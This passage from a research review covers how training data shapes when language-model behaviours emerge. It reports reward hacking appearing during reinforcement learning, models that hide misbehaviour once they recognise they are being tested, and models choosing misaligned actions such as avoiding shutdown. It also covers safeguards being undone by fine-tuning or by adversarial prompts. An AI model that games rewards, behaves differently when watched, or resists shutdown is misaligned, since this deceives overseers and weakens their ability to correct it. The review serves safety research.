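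In simplified form, each new probability is proportional to α × (old probability) + β, where α and β depend on the answers drawn. Suppose the probabilities are 30% correct, 2% hack and 68% other. If α is 1.5 and β is 0.01 for hacking, and the other two probabilities are unchanged before rescaling, the probability of a hack rises to about 3.9% in one step. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

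Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model. They then used it to predict when hacks would first make up half of a 4-billion-weight model's answers under eight new training recipes.

| Forecast based on | Typical error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

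This is a calibrated forecast of timing, made before the target run. A model's hacking rate before training wasn't enough to predict the onset, because some models with higher initial rates took longer to reach 50%. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the hack, so it can't forecast a kind of cheating that nobody has seen.

**The behaviour may be too rare to learn from.** A model can't get a reward for a hack it never tries. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack and each step uses 256 answers, each step has a 23% chance of including at least one hack. If only one answer in 100,000 is a hack, the first one takes about 390 steps to appear on average, and its timing is largely down to chance.

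In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge model a bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Reward hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings. It did not appear in the other two, perhaps because the favoured behaviour was too rare.

Statistics other than frequency can also help predict when a behaviour will appear. Using answers from the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio of the odds of the favoured behaviour in successful answers to its odds in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise on an instruction-following task, the ratio was 0.53 and hacking began at step 478. For a preference for certain words on the same task, it was 1.09 and hacking began at step 116. Across all six settings, higher ratios tended to go with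 earlier hacking (rank correlation −0.83). When a shortcut tends to accompany good answers, training on those answers also reinforces the shortcut. The forecast requires data from the training run itself, has been tested on only six cases, and can't be made for a behaviour that doesn't occur in the first 60 steps.

**If a model recognises tests, its misbehaviour can seem to emerge later than it did.** Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is only 2%. If misbehaviour counts as having emerged when the measured rate reaches 6%, the real rate would have to reach 30% first. Checking for explicit mentions of testing isn't enough to detect this problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model behave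 more safely even if it never mentions being tested.

To address this, developers can measure internal activity on neutral prompts, as Nghiem and colleagues did. But that team calibrated its monitor on the model's answers to tests, so a model that already behaved differently in tests could distort the calibration. The team left this case for future work. Developers could check for the problem using a model like the one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which was trained to leave a marker in its output when it recognises a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They could compare emergence times in tests the model recognises and tests it doesn't, and estimate how far recognition shifts the measured time.

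## Bringing behaviours forward or holding them back through the data

If the training data help determine when a model learns something, a developer can try to change the timing by changing how often relevant examples appear or when in training they appear. The theory makes precise predictions about the effect of frequency. The effect of when examples appear is harder to test, because moving data to another part of training often changes the amount as well.

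### Changing how often a skill appears

In the parity model of Nam and colleagues, emergence time is inversely proportional to frequency. With α = 0.6, frequency falls with rank as k^−1.6, so the tenth skill is about 40 times as common as the hundredth. A developer would therefore need about 40 times as many examples of the hundredth skill to make it emerge as early as the tenth. In a dataset with 1,000 skills, that skill's share of the data would rise from about 0.03% to 1.1%, and the other skills would emerge only about 1% later.

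Moving a skill to the front requires a much larger change to the data mix. For the tenth skill to emerge as early as the first, it would have to make up about 31% of the data, and every other skill would then take about 43% longer to emerge.

The same rule can be used to hold a skill back. If a skill normally emerges a tenth of the way through a run, making its examples more than ten times rarer pushes its emergence past the end. This only delays the skill, though, and a longer run or later fine-tuning could still teach it.

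These figures apply when the skills are separable and equally hard, their frequencies stay constant, and the network starts with small weights and trains with plain gradient descent. The developer also has to recognise which examples exercise the skill. Adam weakens the effect. With the exponent of 0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured, 40 times as many examples would make a skill emerge about 20 times sooner.

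A developer can also adjust the training data this way without a list of skills. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small model, tracked its loss on every example, and then added more of the examples whose loss stayed high. Adding more late-learned examples made a linear attention model learn its features at a more even pace. In language models fine-tuned on maths with AdamW and Muon, it raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms (an increase from 50% to 59%, for instance). Better final accuracy doesn't show that the harder skills emerged sooner, so the language-model results are only indirect evidence about timing.

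### Changing when a skill appears

In the parity model, the timing of the examples makes no difference to the final result. If a skill's frequency p changes during training, its strength R follows

ln(R/(1 − R)) = ln(R₀/(1 − R₀)) + 2η∫p dt

where R₀ is the starting strength and η the learning rate. The integral is proportional to the number of examples of the skill so far. If one network sees 10,000 examples of a skill early in training and another sees them spread over the whole run, the first learns the skill sooner, but both end up equally good at it. When an experiment finds that order affects the final model, the cause must be something this model leaves out, such as dependence between skills, forgetting or a changing learning rate.

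Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, studied how skills depend on each other. They drew an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needed no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. The graph is useful only if some pairs of skills have arrows and others don't. When they grouped one set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present, so the grouping gave almost no guidance. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 3.9% were present. Grouping a third dataset by task category gave 42.7%.

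One test used a puzzle in which each variable's value depends on the one before it. A model trained on an even mixture of questions about the first three variables reached the same loss on questions about the third in 36% fewer steps than a model trained only on those questions. Only a third of the mixture was about the third variable, so training on the mixture took about a fifth as many questions about that variable.

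Chen and colleagues then built an algorithm that adjusts the mixture during training, giving more weight to skills the model hasn't learned yet and to skills that help it learn them. On the puzzle, accuracy was about 36 percentage points higher than with random sampling. A 3-billion-weight model did better after 1 billion tokens of continued training on the algorithm's mixture than after 3 billion tokens on an even mixture of sources.

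These results show that practising related skills helps, but the test used to build the graph compares mixtures, not sequences. An arrow also doesn't necessarily mean that one skill logically requires the other. In three-digit addition, practising the tens digit helped a model learn the ones digit, which doesn't depend on it. Identifying the skills is also difficult. Even on the puzzle, where the correct groups were known, grouping examples by their embeddings was at most 39% accurate. Grouping them by their loss curves over ten training runs was 61% accurate, but a forecast from data alone is supposed to avoid such runs.

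### Sorted text and logic before language

A more direct test of timing is to train models on the same text in different orders. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, using models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, each trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or verb variety, and compared each order with a random one.

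Sorting the training data affected only a few grammatical abilities. For models of up to 410 million weights, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 points on average on one type of wh-question, where the verb's object is missing from its usual place, as in "What did she buy?" The gain was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on one type of quantifier by about 14 points.

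The direction of the sorting also mattered, since reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage. But sorting also changed which sources the models trained on at each stage. The word-frequency order, for example, put more computer code near the beginning. The experiment therefore shows that order can matter, but not that language difficulty was the reason.

Elgaar and Amiri also tracked 14 measurements of the weights in their smallest models and used them to divide training into phases. The models went through the same phases whatever the order of the training data, but spent different amounts of time in each. This fits the earlier evidence that the order of learning is more stable than the timing, although the phases describe the network's weights, not its skills.

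Another approach is to start training with a new kind of data. In *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), a model with 254 million weights first learned to write the next step of formal logical derivations, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. It trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

On 17 tasks from the list by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model that started from random weights. Its final accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model that started from random weights. An equal amount of training on formal languages, such as matching brackets, gave 80.3%, and training on simple algorithms gave 76.8%, so the content of the early data mattered. The models differed little on a standard grammar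 test, where they all improved quickly and then levelled off.

This is a large effect, but it may not come from timing. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same derivations later, or on a mix of them and ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%, so the averages exclude skills that were too hard for all the models.

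### Examples that help at one stage and hurt at another

If timing matters, the same example should have different effects at different points in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The influence of one example on another is how much the loss on the second changes when the first gets slightly more weight in training. Standard methods compute this influence once, for the finished model, whereas stagewise data attribution computes it throughout training.

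For a deep linear network, the influence of a training example can be derived from the exact solution. Raising the example's weight from 1 to 1 + ε changes the input-output correlation matrix from C to C + εyxᵀ, where x is the example's input and y its correct output. This increases the singular values of the modes the example contributes to, so the network learns them sooner. It also shifts the patterns of those modes towards the example. Putting the new singular values and patterns into the formula for the learning curves gives the effect on any other example at any time.

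The network had to learn the features of eight plants and animals. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later the extra weight hurt, because until the network had learned to tell mammals from birds, the weight made its answers about the sparrow more like its answers about the dog.

Lee and colleagues checked the timing by removing the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. Averaging over the whole run could have hidden both effects.

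They found a similar result for induction heads in language models. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the heads began to form sped up their formation much more than doing so earlier, possibly because repeated text does little to train an induction head until the model has a previous-token head to build on. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also found that no special batch triggers the onset. Together, these results suggest that the timing of the data affects induction heads more than the choice of examples does.

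### Safety data during pretraining

Developers usually add most safety training after pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added it during pretraining and tested whether its effects lasted. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this tuning, all the models rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems and tested them again.

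| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The rewritten text explained why its subject was dangerous. In the full method, unsafe passages also contained a warning tag. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag.

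Maini and colleagues found that pretraining on only the safest text made their models less safe. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Making a harmful topic rarer in the data can therefore also hold back the skill of recognising and refusing it.

Models that saw the tags only during instruction tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the maths training, compared with about 8% for models trained with the full method. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models trained to reflect on the safety of text. Fine-tuning quickly removed this behaviour from models that had learned it only after pretraining, but not from models that had also learned it during pretraining.

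*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) infers from studies in this area that when data enter training determines how durably they shape the model. The two comparisons above don't establish this, because the models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it.

### Whether an early start matters

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety data. They kept the model size and the kinds of safety data the same, and added the data from the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before that point, the models trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model.

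| Test | Ordinary answers | Answers filtered using the tags |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat safeguards | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The benefit remained after the maths training, but no single starting point was best. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites this study as evidence that earlier safety data produce more robust models. That holds for most of the tests with filtered answers, but not for ordinary tests.

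A later start also means less safety data. The model that started at 60% had only 40% as much training with it as the model that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That result shows that more isn't always better, but there could still be an ideal amount that the full 600 billion tokens exceeds. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the number of safety tokens fixed and move them to different parts of the run.

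*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that, with another kind of data, starting late can work almost as well. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-weight models on ordinary text with added documents about AI systems, then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether an AI should avoid being shut down. A model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% when about 1% of the training data described AI systems behaving well, and 51% when a similar share described them behaving badly.

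The difference remained after further training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the positive documents appeared. After the further training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% if the documents had appeared throughout base-model training and 15.2% if they had appeared only in the last 1%. The late version used about a tenth as many documents, so the number of documents alone explains little of the result. The comparison still doesn't isolate timing, because a tenth of the documents might have been enough at any stage, or documents near the end might have a larger effect since the model has less time to forget them. The experiment used one training run per setting, so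 the two-point difference could also be due to chance.

These effects don't necessarily survive later training that works against them. The positive documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what a model had learned from alignment data in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, though its experiments mostly used one simple setting. Surviving harmless maths training is a much easier test, so a developer can't conclude from it that a behaviour will last.

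### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer who wants to prevent a skill can try to remove almost all the training data that teaches it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strong filter removed about 8.4% of the documents from the first 500 billion tokens and 9.4% from the last 50 billion. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no apparent loss in unrelated abilities.

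This effect survived later fine-tuning better than safeguards added after training did. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Other researchers had usually undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back.

The S-shaped learning curves suggest a reason. A skill the model has never practised is still near its starting strength, so anyone teaching it must get through the long initial plateau. A safeguard added after training may leave the skill near full strength and only suppress its use. This explanation is an analogy with the solved models, since O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the strength of individual modes.

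Their main comparisons concern the amount of dangerous text, not its timing. A weaker filter removed about half as many documents from the last 50 billion tokens, leaving more biology text there.

Filtering training data seems to work better for withholding knowledge than for preventing behaviour. A model can't easily work out specialised biological facts from unrelated text, but it can comply with a harmful request without having seen one like it. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, while adding positive examples lowered it much further.

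Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage there, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics blocked this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.
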